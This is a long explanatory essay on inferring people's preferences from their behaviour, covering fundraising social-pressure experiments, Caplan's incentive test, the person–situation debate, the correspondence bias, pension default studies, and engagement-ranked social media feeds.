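Between April and October 2008, fundraisers visited 7,668 households in towns around Chicago. They collected for either a well-regarded local children's hospital or a hurricane research centre in North Carolina that few residents knew. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on their doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group received a flyer with a box they could tick to keep the fundraisers from knocking.

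People who enjoy giving would be expected to stay in when they know a fundraiser is coming, whereas those who give only because they find it hard to refuse would go out, ignore the bell or tick the box. Without a flyer, about 41 per cent of households answered the door. The plain flyer reduced this by 9 per cent and the flyer with a box by 23 per cent, counting those who ticked the box as not answering. Between 10 and 12 per cent of households ticked it.

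The plain flyer had almost no effect on the share of households that gave. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that it led some willing donors to stay at home and a similar number of reluctant ones to stay away. The opt-out box reduced giving by 28 per cent for the hospital and 40 per cent for the hurricane centre. The share of households giving more than $10 hardly changed, but the share giving $10 or less fell from about 4 per cent without a flyer to about half that when households could opt out.

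The evidence that people avoided the fundraisers is much stronger than the evidence that this reduced giving. In the raw figures, a larger share of households gave to the hospital after receiving the flyer with the box (7.9 per cent) than with no flyer (6.8 per cent). The fall in giving appears only after the researchers adjust for the fundraiser, the date, the place, the hour and the wealth of the street. They had good reason to adjust, because they did not run every treatment in every period and donations dropped sharply during the financial crisis that autumn. But even the adjusted fall is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only when they combine the two charities. They also predicted that, with the reluctant donors gone, a larger share of the people who opened the door would give. In the treatment with the box the share was smaller, though chance could explain this.

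### Putting a price on saying no

To estimate how much each motive matters, DellaVigna and colleagues wrote down a model of someone deciding whether to answer the door and how much to give. Compared with being out, meeting the fundraiser and giving g dollars is worth

a · ln[(Γ + g)/Γ] − g − S(10 − g).

The first term is the pleasure of giving, where a is the person's altruism towards the charity and Γ sets how quickly the pleasure from each extra dollar declines as the gift grows. The second is the cost of the gift. The last is social pressure, which is greatest if she gives nothing and disappears once she gives $10. For the hospital, the estimates are 10.6 for Γ and 0.375 for S, so giving nothing is as unpleasant as losing $3.75. With these estimates, the model predicts the following for people with different levels of altruism.

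| Altruism (a) | Gift if there were no pressure | Gift at the door | Value of being in when the fundraiser calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | −$3.75 |
| 8 | $0 | $2.20 | −$3.62 |
| 15 | $4.40 | $10 | About zero |
| 30 | $19.40 | $19.40 | +$11.80 |

The person with an altruism of 8 gives $2.20 only because refusing would be slightly worse. The person with an altruism of 15 would happily give $4.40, but pressure raises her gift to $10 and cancels out her pleasure.

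The researchers estimated the distribution of altruism mostly from the larger gifts. In the model, pressure doesn't affect gifts above $10, so someone who gives $20 must have an altruism of 10.6 + 20, or 30.6.

To estimate the pressure in dollars, the researchers visited another 11,900 households with a survey, varying its length and offering $0, $5 or $10 for completing it. From how many more people answered the door when the survey was shorter or better paid, they estimated that each dollar a visit is worth to someone who has noticed the flyer changes her chance of answering by 4 percentage points. Someone who would refuse the hospital expects to lose the equivalent of $3.75 from a visit, so noticing the flyer lowers her chance of answering by 15 points. Only about a third of households seem to have noticed the flyer, so the average fall across a group of such people would be about 5 points,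 close to the 4-point fall that the researchers observed for the hospital.

They estimate that about 75 per cent of households had no altruism towards either charity. They put the discomfort of refusing the hurricane centre at the equivalent of $1.44, less than for the hospital, perhaps because people find it easier to turn away a charity they don't know. Three quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure, but only 52 per cent were better off for the visit. The average visit for the hospital raised 72 cents, or 24 cents after the fundraiser's wages, and left the household the equivalent of $1.10 worse off.

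The dollar figures depend on the model. When the researchers changed the assumed distribution of altruism, the estimated cost of refusing the hospital ranged from $2.42 to $5.00. The finding that about half of donors would rather have avoided the visit changed less. A model without social pressure fitted the data far worse.

People might also have avoided the fundraisers because they didn't want to spend time talking to them. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that people who wanted to give but not to talk would have donated by post or online, and only one household did. This is good evidence about people who would have given $50, but someone who would have given $5 at the door may not have thought it worth the effort to donate by post or online.

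A harder problem is that people may feel differently when the fundraiser arrives. Someone who dreads the visit when she reads the flyer may be glad to give once she hears about the hospital. The researchers acknowledge that the model would then estimate her preferences at the time she read the flyer. We cannot tell from who answered the door which of the two preferences should count. Benjamin and colleagues faced the same difficulty with people who change their minds at the counter.

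Even so, a gift alone shows only that the donor preferred giving to refusing in front of the fundraiser, whereas the flyer lets her avoid both. A similar test for the woman who bought a burger while a colleague was watching would be to tell her when he will be in the canteen and see whether she eats at another time.

### Caplan's gun-to-the-head test

A modest payment could outweigh a social pressure cost of a few dollars. In *The Economics of Szasz*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2006) proposes using incentives as a general test of whether someone's behaviour comes from a preference or a constraint. A constraint limits what a person can do, while a preference determines what she does within those limits. Caplan builds on the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who called mental illness a myth, and argues that many psychiatric diagnoses describe unusual preferences. For instance, he models alcoholism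 as an exceptionally strong preference for alcohol.

To settle unclear cases, Caplan asks whether incentives alone would change the behaviour. If an alcoholic would stop drinking with a gun to his head, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. A paralysed man could not walk under any threat. If the behaviour doesn't change, Caplan says it is highly likely, but not certain, that the person is unable to act differently.

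Milder incentives often work too. Caplan cites research showing that people buy less of a hard drug when its price rises, and that many heavy users of drugs or alcohol will abstain for a moderate payment. In a 2018 post on Econlib, he compares "I can't stop drinking" with "I can't come to your party", which usually means the speaker would rather do something else.

*Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, accepts one of Caplan's points, that findings about genes and the brain can't refute him because ordinary preferences also have biological causes. Genes influence people's politics, and drugs can make someone less extraverted, but nobody concludes that politics or extraversion is a disease. Alexander objects to the line Caplan draws between preferences and constraints. His first example is Alice, who has always had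 problems concentrating.

In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan summarises this objection as the claim that the distinction is fuzzy. He welcomes the concession about biology because he still hears arguments from genetics and drugs that he considers logically irrelevant. He also points out that he claimed only that a large fraction of mental illness consists of unusual preferences, and says he is not convinced that every supposed mental illness is non-existent. The economist Tyler Cowen had accused him of an odd turn towards behaviourism. In *Mental Illness and Behaviorism*, Caplan replies that unusual preferences usually fit the facts better than illness does. He thinks his critics are the ones who cannot imagine that people really want to do strange things.

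Caplan had already granted in his 2006 article that some cases are hard to classify, and he introduced his test to deal with them. But the test does not separate preferences from constraints even in his own example of influenza. He represents the illness as a tighter constraint on how a person can divide her day between walking and resting. Suppose she can normally walk four miles in an hour, but only two when she has flu. Each mile now takes up 30 minutes she could have spent resting, instead of 15, so she may sensibly walk less even though her preferences haven't changed. Since she could still walk a mile at gunpoint, her staying in bed would count as a preference under the test, even though only her walking speed has changed.

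The same could be true of Alice. Suppose a page of paperwork takes most people ten minutes and her forty. If she finishes the page under threat, that shows she is able to, but not whether she normally leaves it undone because she dislikes paperwork more than other people do or because it takes her four times as long. An observer would learn more by timing her while she tries her hardest than by noting that she finishes.

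A threat also shows only what someone can do while it lasts. A drinker who can refuse one glass at gunpoint might not be able to refuse every glass for a year. The payment programmes are better evidence for Caplan, because they suggest that many heavy users can abstain for longer than a moment, at least while the payments continue. The test is harder to apply to delusions. Caplan suggests that people may hold some false beliefs because they like them, but a threat could make someone deny a belief without showing whether he had stopped holding it.

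When a person responds to an incentive, Caplan's test shows that she had an alternative and that the incentive made it worth taking. It shows much less about what she values. In the fundraising model, the donor with an altruism of 8 gives $2.20 because refusing would leave her 13 cents worse off, so an offer of 20 cents to refuse would change her mind. The test would correctly show that she preferred giving to refusing, but not that she would have paid up to $3.62 to be out when the fundraiser called.

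One could look for similar behavior in a drinker, such as paying to keep himself away from alcohol. Caplan distrusts expressions of regret because they are an easy way to avoid blame, but regret is harder to doubt when the person gives up money or convenience to remove the temptation. Caplan also says that some addicts want only to be left alone with their habit. If they turned down even a free, convenient way to avoid the drug, that would be better evidence for his view than their response to being threatened with a gun.

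## Psychological studies of traits and situations

Students playing the dictator game gave far less often once they could also take money. Psychologists had argued over results like this for decades in the *person–situation debate*. Some held that behavior comes mainly from *traits*, lasting tendencies such as honesty or sociability, while others held that it comes mainly from circumstances. If the second group was right, an observer would learn a lot about the situation from a single act but little about the person.

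### The case for circumstances

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody would find out. A child might mark her own test, report her own score in an athletic contest or handle a box of coins. *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) reports that a child who was honest in one situation was not especially likely to be honest in another. The average correlation between different kinds of test was only a little above 0.2. Roger Burton reanalysed the data in 1963 and also found a modest general tendency towards honesty.

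Walter Mischel's 1968 review, *Personality and Assessment*, extended the doubt to traits in general. According to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, the argument against traits rested on the claim that correlations between personality and behaviour, or between behaviour in two situations, seldom exceed 0.30, or at most 0.40. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9 per cent of the variance. At that correlation, if both measures follow a bell curve, someone who is above average in one situation has a 60 per cent chance of being above average in the other, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

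Darley and Batson's experiment became one of the best-known demonstrations of how much circumstances matter. Over three days in December 1970, they asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk, either on the jobs that suit seminary students or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helped a wounded stranger after a priest and a Levite had walked past him. An assistant then sent each student to the building next door to record the talk. He told some that they were late, some that the people there were ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare.

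On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. The man was working with the researchers but did not know what the student had prepared or how rushed the student was. Students counted as helping if they stopped for him or told someone else about him. Of the 47 students, the researchers excluded four who became suspicious and three whose sessions went wrong. The percentages below are Darley and Batson's, and the head counts are calculated from the average scores they report.

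| What the assistant said | Students | Helped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| They are ready for you | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| You are late | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The effect of hurry is statistically significant, but the two extreme groups contained only 18 students, so its size is very uncertain.

The subject of the talk seems to have mattered less. Of the 19 students who were going to speak about the Good Samaritan, 10 (53 per cent) helped, compared with 6 of the other 21 (29 per cent). Darley and Batson conclude that thinking about the parable did not increase helping, because chance could explain the difference. But a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 54, so the parable could have had a large effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Anthony Greenwald reanalysed the results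 in 1975 and argued that they should make readers more confident that the parable increases helping.

The hurried students' behaviour also leaves their values unclear. Almost all of them later mentioned the man as someone who had possibly needed help, but some had not seen him that way as they passed, like the diner who overlooks a dish. Others arrived looking anxious, and Darley and Batson think these students had decided not to stop. They were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them, so stopping for one person meant letting another down. For them, hurry changed the outcomes they were choosing between, as the queue did for the woman buying salad. A student could care equally about strangers in all three conditions and still stop in only one.

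The experiment also cannot show that the students lacked stable traits, because each of them passed the man only once. Suppose every student had a fixed degree of helpfulness and stopped if it was above some threshold, which was higher when he was late. The most helpful tenth would stop even when late, and about 60 per cent would stop when they had time. These percentages would roughly match the table, yet the students' ranking by helpfulness would stay the same. None of the three kinds of religiosity that Darley and Batson measured predicted who helped, but religiosity is a different trait from helpfulness.

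### What averages add

Mischel's ceiling applies mostly to single acts, and a single act is a poor measure of a trait, just as one exam question is a poor measure of what a student knows. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* credits Seymour Epstein with showing in 1979 that, for several kinds of response, measurements become more reliable when psychologists average them over more occasions.

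A short calculation shows why. Suppose each act reflects a lasting tendency plus influences that change from one occasion to the next, such as mood or the weather. Scale the acts so that their variance is 1. If two single acts have a correlation of r, the tendency accounts for r of the variance and the passing influences for 1 − r. Averaging k acts leaves the contribution of the tendency unchanged, but if the passing influences are independent, it divides their variance by k. The correlation between two such averages is therefore

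r / [r + (1 − r)/k] = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula. For single acts with a correlation of 0.2, two averages of 20 acts each have a correlation of

(20 × 0.2) / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4/4.8 ≈ 0.83.

Under the same assumptions, the correlation between an average of k acts and the person's next single act is r / √(r + (1 − r)/k).

| Acts in the average | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with one further act |
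|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

The last column cannot exceed √0.2, or about 0.45, however many acts the observer has seen. Even someone who knew a person's trait perfectly would predict her next act poorly, because the passing influences on that act have yet to happen. Mischel's low correlations and Epstein's high ones are therefore compatible. If lunches worked this way, a month of receipts would be a good guide to how much salad a diner will buy next month compared with other diners, but a much weaker guide to what she will eat tomorrow.

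The formula also assumes that the 20 acts come from the range of circumstances in which the observer wants to predict behavior. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* distinguishes a person's stability over time from her consistency across situations. Averaging her choices over days in one canteen improves only the estimate of what she does in that canteen. Even a score based on many decisions in an experiment did not predict how consistently the supermarket customers in southern China bought food.

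William Fleeson's work gives some evidence that returning to the same places does not fully explain why people seem stable. He asked people to report several times a day how they were behaving, for instance how talkative they were at that moment. Each person's behaviour varied widely, so that a typical introvert was quite often outgoing, but a person's average in one week was close to their average in another. In a later laboratory study, observers rated the behaviour of 97 people who each attended 20 hour-long sessions. The participants could not choose their surroundings as they would in daily life, yet their averages were highly consistent, with correlations of about 0.8. Most of the variation was again within each person rather than between people.

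Trait questionnaires also predict these averages fairly well. Across a set of studies using this approach, people's general descriptions of themselves correlated with their average behaviour at 0.42 to 0.56, which is above Mischel's ceiling.

### Measuring situations on the same scale

If a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 is too small to matter, many famous effects of situations are too small as well. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several classic experiments into correlations, including the seminarian study and Stanley Milgram's research on obedience. Most were close to 0.4. In Darley and Batson's own analysis, hurry correlated −0.37 with whether a student helped and −0.42 with how much help he gave.

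This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses traits because their correlations are small, but it doesn't establish that traits and situations are equally powerful. A correlation depends on which people and situations the researchers compare. If Darley and Batson had run only the most and least hurried conditions and obtained the same results, the correlation between hurry and helping would have been about −0.55 instead of −0.37. The students were also all training at one seminary, so they may have differed less in their wish to help than strangers on a street would. In a more varied group, traits could have explained more of the difference in who stopped.

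An observer who has seen one act should therefore change her view of the person only slightly, unless she knows that the circumstances gave most people little reason to act that way. The one late student who helped is more likely to be unusually helpful than any of the five who helped with time to spare. Seeing many acts lets her be more confident about the person's average, but she needs to have seen them in different circumstances before applying that average to a new one.

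### Essays written to order

Psychologists have also studied how well ordinary observers follow this advice. In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967), students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro, supposedly by a classmate. Some were told that the writer had chosen the side, and others that an instructor had assigned it. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). A teaching page from Carleton College gives the average estimates.

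| Who picked the side | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The instructor | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

Jones and Harris had reasoned that an assigned essay shouldn't reveal anything about its writer. Readers gave assigned essays less weight, but the difference between the attitudes they inferred from the two essays was still half as large as when the writers chose their positions freely. Psychologists call this tendency the *correspondence bias*. The most famous explanation for it is the *fundamental attribution error*, Lee Ross's 1977 term for people's supposed habit of underestimating the influence of situations and overestimating that of character.

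The finding seems solid. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that the large Many Labs 2 project (2018) replicated a later version of the essay experiment. Park (2018), however, concludes from two studies in Korea that the essay method may produce part of the effect, although people also seem to have a real tendency to infer too much. The main dispute is whether the readers are making a mistake at all.

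### When an assigned essay is evidence

Jones and Harris's ideal requires the instruction to remove any connection between a writer's attitude and the essay. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, argue that real instructions rarely do this. In a study published in 1980, Steven Sherman asked students to write in favour of a controversial school policy, and only about 67 per cent complied. If those who refuse are mostly opponents of the policy, a finished essay is some evidence that its author does not oppose it.

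Suppose 20 per cent of students support Castro. An instructor tells one student to write in his favour, and she does. Assume that 95 per cent of supporters would write the essay and that 80 per cent of opponents would. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is a supporter is the share of students who support Castro and write the essay, divided by the share who write it at all:

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80) = 0.19/0.83 ≈ 0.23.

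The reader should raise her estimate from 20 to 23 per cent. The result depends on how differently the two groups respond.

| Circumstances | Supporters who write it | Opponents who write it | Chance the author is a supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| Assigned, few opponents refuse | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| Assigned, many opponents refuse | 95% | 60% | 28% |
| Assigned, both groups refuse equally | 70% | 70% | 20% |

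The bottom row illustrates a point that Jennings (2010) makes with a similar model in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*. An assigned essay is uninformative about its writer's attitude if supporters and opponents of the assigned position are equally likely to follow the instruction, even when many people ignore it. If students refused only because they were lazy, for example, the remaining essays would be no more informative. To infer an attitude from an essay, readers therefore need to believe that opponents refuse more often than supporters.

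Walker and colleagues use a version in which attitudes and pressures vary by degree. If a is the probability of an act, d the strength of the person's disposition towards it and s the pressure from the situation, then

ln [a / (1 − a)] = s + d.

This has the same form as the softmax rule for two options, with the scaled utility gap split into one part from the person and one from the circumstances. In their example, a museum visitor with a disposition of 1 puts money in the donation jar 73 per cent of the time when alone. If a member of staff watching the jar raises this to 92 per cent, the pressure is about 1.5. Someone who only saw the visitor's choices with staff present could estimate the sum of disposition and pressure, roughly 2.5, but not how much of it was generosity.

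An observer who has an independent estimate of the pressure can judge people's dispositions more accurately. Walker and colleagues consider visitors whose dispositions average 0, so that a typical visitor is as likely to donate as not. After seeing a visitor donate, the observer should estimate that visitor's disposition at 0.39 if there was no pressure, 0.75 if something strongly discouraged donating, and 0.08 if the staff had pleaded for money.

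Two other experiments fit this account better than they fit a general tendency to ignore situations. In a 1971 experiment, Jones and colleagues varied how strongly students argued for or against legalising marijuana. When readers thought an instructor had assigned the side, they took a weak essay for legalisation as a sign that its author opposed it. The same reasoning leads an employer to worry about a lukewarm letter of recommendation. In an experiment George Quattrone published in 1982, readers knew the author's views and had to judge whether the experimenter had pressured him. They inferred some pressure towards the side he took even when his own views could explain the essay. If people always favoured character over circumstances, they should have made the opposite mistake.

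### Consistent but still wrong

Readers can reason logically and still misjudge a writer's attitude. Jennings describes earlier work by Glenn Reeder and colleagues, in which participants read essays by other participants and estimated the writers' attitudes. Their estimates were closer to the positions argued in the essays than the writers' self-reported attitudes were. Jennings therefore thinks that readers may reason consistently from a mistaken belief about how much pressure the writers were under.

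His own data fit this suggestion. He showed 246 people essays for or against the death penalty and told them that the authors had been assigned a side at random. Readers who thought the situation left the author less choice inferred a less extreme attitude, as they should under Bayes' rule, though the relationship was weak (a partial correlation of −0.16). Some readers believed the author had some control over which side he got, despite the random assignment. They inferred an attitude of 1.21 in the direction of the essay, on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 0.73 for the rest.

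Forsyth (2004), in *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts*, also considers whether readers believe that few situations remove all choice. That belief is reasonable in general, but it could mislead them about a classroom where nearly everyone does as the instructor asks.

Walker and colleagues' model raises the same concern. They assume that 88 per cent of people with neutral views would write the assigned essay, and call this conservative because actual compliance in Sherman's study was lower and participants in another study expected 85 per cent. But they also assume that attitudes vary widely. With their figures, someone whose attitude is one standard deviation against the assigned side would comply only 38 per cent of the time, and average compliance would be about 75 per cent, which is lower than the participants expected. Walker and colleagues say they are explaining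 the pattern of judgements rather than the exact ratings, and the pattern does appear whenever opponents refuse more often. But whether readers infer the right *amount* depends on how many opponents would refuse.

Writing the essay can also change the writer's attitude. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment across many laboratories in which people wrote in favour of something they opposed. Afterwards, these participants reported less negative attitudes than people who had written a neutral essay, whether or not the researchers had stressed that they were free to refuse. A reader who infers that the author is now slightly more sympathetic than the average student may therefore be right, even if she wasn't before writing the essay.

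Collecting more observations does not correct a mistaken view of the situation. Suppose the woman in the canteen buys a burger at each of ten lunches with her colleague watching. She would buy one in front of him 95 per cent of the time if she prefers burgers and 80 per cent of the time if she prefers salad. Each lunch therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers burgers by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and ten independent lunches multiply them by 5.6. Now suppose an observer underestimates the colleague's influence and thinks that someone who prefers salad would buy a burger only 40 per cent of the time. He would multiply the odds by 2.4 after one lunch, which is a fairly small error, but by about 5,700 after ten. Averaging removes influences that differ from day to day, such as mood, but it does not remove the colleague's influence, because he is there every time.

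## Field data on pension defaults and social media use

An employer that offers a pension has to decide what happens to staff who do nothing, and this default pushes most employees in the same direction. Each employee usually faces only one default, so economists can't tell from her record what she would have done under another. They have tried to work this out by comparing groups of employees who faced different defaults.

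### A change of default at one firm

In the best-known comparison, *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company with a 401(k) plan, a workplace pension with tax advantages. Before April 1998, employees had to sign up to join. From then on, the firm enrolled new recruits automatically unless they opted out, and put 3 per cent of their pay into a money market fund, the most cautious investment on offer. The firm also dropped a one-year wait before employees could join, but this seems to have made little difference to how many did.

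About 86 per cent of the recruits hired under automatic enrolment were in the plan in June 1999, compared with 49 per cent of those hired in the year before the change. This difference of 37 percentage points probably understates the effect of the default, because the earlier recruits had had an extra year to join. When they had been at the firm only as long as the later recruits, 37 per cent had joined. That makes the difference 49 points, which probably overstates the effect, because the earlier recruits had by then been eligible for only three months. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account and found an effect of 40 points. Adding 50 per cent to employees' savings would have had about the same effect.

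The default also influenced how people saved. Of the recruits hired under automatic enrolment, 61 per cent kept both the 3 per cent rate and the money market fund, a combination that only 1 per cent of earlier employees had chosen. Some of them would have saved more without the default. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4 to 4.4 per cent of pay, and Madrian and Shea calculate that about 12 per cent of recruits contributed 3 per cent but would otherwise have joined at a different rate. Someone who inferred preferences directly from the pension records would have to conclude that people hired in April had quite different tastes from people hired in March.

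Madrian and Shea think that most of the people who stayed in the plan wanted to be there. Those who opted out did so in their first month, and participation then stayed at about 85 per cent. Over 15 months, the share of employees who had changed their contribution or their fund rose from 7 to 37 per cent. So employees did eventually make changes to their pensions, but few left the plan. Madrian and Shea acknowledge, however, that people may value a pension more once they have one. If so, the default partly created the preference that staying in the plan seems to reveal.

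### Employees who choose against the default

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, used data from the same firm to estimate how many employees preferred to enrol. In their sample, 49.1 per cent enrolled when they had to sign up and 85.9 per cent when they had to opt out. Their method rests on four assumptions:

- the default does not change which option an employee prefers
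- employees hired before and after the change would have behaved alike under the same default
- anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses
- nobody defies the default by enrolling only when she has to sign up.

Under the last assumption, a choice against the default shows what the employee would have chosen under the other default. An employee who signs up would also have stayed in if the firm had enrolled her, and one who opts out would not have signed up. The two enrolment rates are then enough to work out how many employees would enrol under both defaults, under neither, or only if enrolled automatically.

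| Type of employee | Must sign up | Must opt out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enrols | In | In | 49.1% |
| Never enrols | Out | Out | 100 − 85.9 = 14.1% |
| Follows the default | Out | In | 85.9 − 49.1 = 36.8% |
| Defies the default | In | Out | 0%, by assumption |

Employees who choose consistently make up 49.1 + 14.1 = 63.2 per cent of all employees, and 49.1/63.2 = 77.7 per cent of them prefer to enrol. The enrolment rates don't show what the other 36.8 per cent prefer. The share of all employees who prefer to enrol could therefore be anywhere from 49.1 per cent, if none of this group do, to 85.9 per cent, if all of them do.

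These limits depend on which enrolment rate we use for the earlier recruits. When they had been at the firm as long as the later recruits, 37 per cent of them had enrolled. If we use that rate, only 51 per cent of employees would be consistent. About 73 per cent of those would prefer to enrol, and the share of all employees who prefer to enrol could be anywhere from 37 to 86 per cent. We could still conclude that most consistent employees want the pension, but no longer that about half of all employees or more want it.

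We can conclude much less if some people might defy the default. Suppose 60 per cent of staff at another firm enrol when they have to sign up and 80 per cent when they have to opt out. It could be that 40 per cent always enrol, 40 per cent follow the default and 20 per cent defy it. If everyone who follows or defies the default would rather not have a pension, then 60 per cent of staff don't want one, although a majority enrols under either default. Such extreme defiance seems unlikely with pensions. Goldin and Reck found that automatic enrolment raised participation in every group of employees they could observe, as we would expect if few people defied the default.

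The assumption that the default does not affect preferences is more doubtful, because employees may treat it as advice. Madrian and Shea found that longer-serving employees who joined the plan after the change were much more likely than earlier joiners to pick the money market fund, although the firm had not enrolled them and they had to choose a fund themselves. Goldin and Reck reply that if employees were taking the default as advice, those outside automatic enrolment would also have moved towards the 3 per cent contribution rate, and they did not. Both observations could be correct, since people may want guidance on funds but feel able to decide how much to save. Neither shows directly whether employees took the default as advice to enrol.

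### Guessing what the followers want

To narrow the range, Goldin and Reck compared employees who differed in pay, age, sex and race. Those earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning less than $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. This suggests that people who follow the default are less keen on the pension than people who choose consistently. The estimates depend on how much less keen we assume they are.

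| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Followers who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They are no keener than consistent employees | 0–78% | 49–78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They follow the default because they have little to gain by changing it | 56% | 69% |

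In the last row, each employee compares the trouble of acting with what she would gain. Those who follow the default are then close to indifferent, so it makes sense that their preferences are more evenly split. The estimates of 69 and 75 per cent are close, but their closeness is weak support for either, because both depend on assumed preferences for more than a third of employees.

There is better evidence that the estimates reflect what employees want. The employer's contributions belong to employees only after two years, so a recruit who expects to leave sooner has less reason to join. Goldin and Reck found that the groups with the strongest estimated preference for enrolment were also the most likely to be at the firm two years later. The estimates explained over 90 per cent of the differences in retention between groups. But this does not rule out a mistake common to some groups. Young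 and low-paid employees may leave early and also give too much weight to spending now. The method counts an employee who would turn down the pension under either default as not wanting it, even if she will wish at 65 that she had joined.

### Trusting only choices that are never reversed

An observer can also leave open what employees who follow the default want. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that an observer should rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. By this rule, an employee who would enrol under both defaults prefers enrolment, but the rule does not rank the two options for an employee who follows the default. Under weak assumptions, these rankings never contain a cycle. Bernheim and Rangel also show that any rule that ranks more options will sometimes overrule what people choose.

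The rule often can't rank two options. It can't rank salad and burgers for the woman in the canteen, because she bought one burger when she could have had salad, and nine more years of salads would not change that. Goldin and Reck object that an employer deciding which default to use learns nothing from the rule about the very employees whose behaviour depends on the default. The rule is also hard to apply when each person faces only one default, because an employee's enrolment doesn't show whether she would have chosen differently under another default.

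Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule does not settle every case. They suggest refining it by letting an observer who has good reason to distrust choices made under one default ignore them and rank the options by the remaining choices. Observers rarely have such a reason with pensions, because people may be passive under either default. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, found that how ambiguous the best default is depends on the model of why people stick with defaults and on which of their choices the analyst counts.

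Whether the lack of a ranking is a fault depends on the employee. One who is happy with or without the pension, as the woman might be with whichever dish is at the front of the counter, may have no preference to find. But an employee who wants the pension and never opened the letter about it does have a preference, and the rule still gives no ranking for her because her choices are the same as the first employee's.

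### What employees do later

Following employees for longer helps distinguish people who don't want to save from people who haven't got round to it. Choukhmane (2019), in a draft of *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found that after three years the typical employee who had to sign up had roughly caught up in total contributions with the typical employee who was enrolled automatically. Many of those who did nothing at first were apparently postponing saving rather than rejecting it.

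Choukhmane also followed British workers as they changed jobs. The government introduced automatic enrolment in stages from 2012, starting with the largest employers, so some people moved from a firm that had to enrol them to one that did not. They were 12.6 percentage points less likely to join the new employer's pension than people who arrived at the same firm in the same year from an employer without automatic enrolment. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 25 points, but it counts against the idea that automatic enrolment teaches people a lasting habit of saving. These workers may have felt they had already saved enough for the time being.

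The published version, Choukhmane (2025), uses data from over 100 American plans and the British survey. Automatic enrolment clearly raised saving after 12 months. By 36 months the average increase was modest, but savings were more equal. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, a study of nine American plans, Choi, Laibson and colleagues also found a small long-run effect. Automatic enrolment added 0.6 per cent of income to the saving rate. They allowed for people changing jobs and withdrawing their pensions when they left.

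Earlier economists had estimated that employees must dislike changing their contribution as much as losing thousands of dollars, because those who didn't sign up seemed to be giving up large tax savings and employer contributions. But employees lose much less by waiting if they can make up for it by saving more later, and Choukhmane can explain the observed behaviour with a cost of only about $250. An employee who does nothing for a year may therefore have only a slight preference for waiting, or none at all, so her inaction is poor evidence of how much she wants to save over her life.

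An experimenter could learn more about people who follow a default by making it easier to act against it. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Suppose 40 per cent of customers allow this when they have to opt in and 65 per cent when they have to opt out. The company then simplifies the form, and the figures become 45 and 50 per cent. The share who follow the default has fallen from 25 to 5 per cent, so 20 per cent of customers have started to choose consistently. The share who allow the use of their data under either default has risen from 40 to 45 per cent, so a quarter of the customers who stopped following the default want to share their data. If the simpler form changes only how easily people can act, these customers had the same preferences when they were following the default.

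### Why heavier use can mean lower value

Social media companies have far more data on each person than pension providers, because they can record every post that someone reads, likes or skips. They usually rank posts by predicting which ones will keep a user engaged. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can go wrong even if the predictions are accurate. In their model, a user sometimes goes on to the next post on impulse and sometimes stops to consider whether it is worth her time.

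Suppose a feed has five posts that are each worth 2 units more to a reader than whatever else she would be doing, followed by an endless supply of posts that are each worth 1 unit less. If she always stops to think, she reads five posts and gains 10 units. Suppose instead that the later posts tempt her, and each time she could leave, she has a 90 per cent chance of reading another on impulse. She then reads an average of 0.9/0.1 = 9 of them, for a total of 14 posts and a gain of 10 − 9 = 1 unit. She reads nearly three times as much but gains only a tenth as much from it. At 95 per cent, she reads an average of 24 posts and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had never opened the app.

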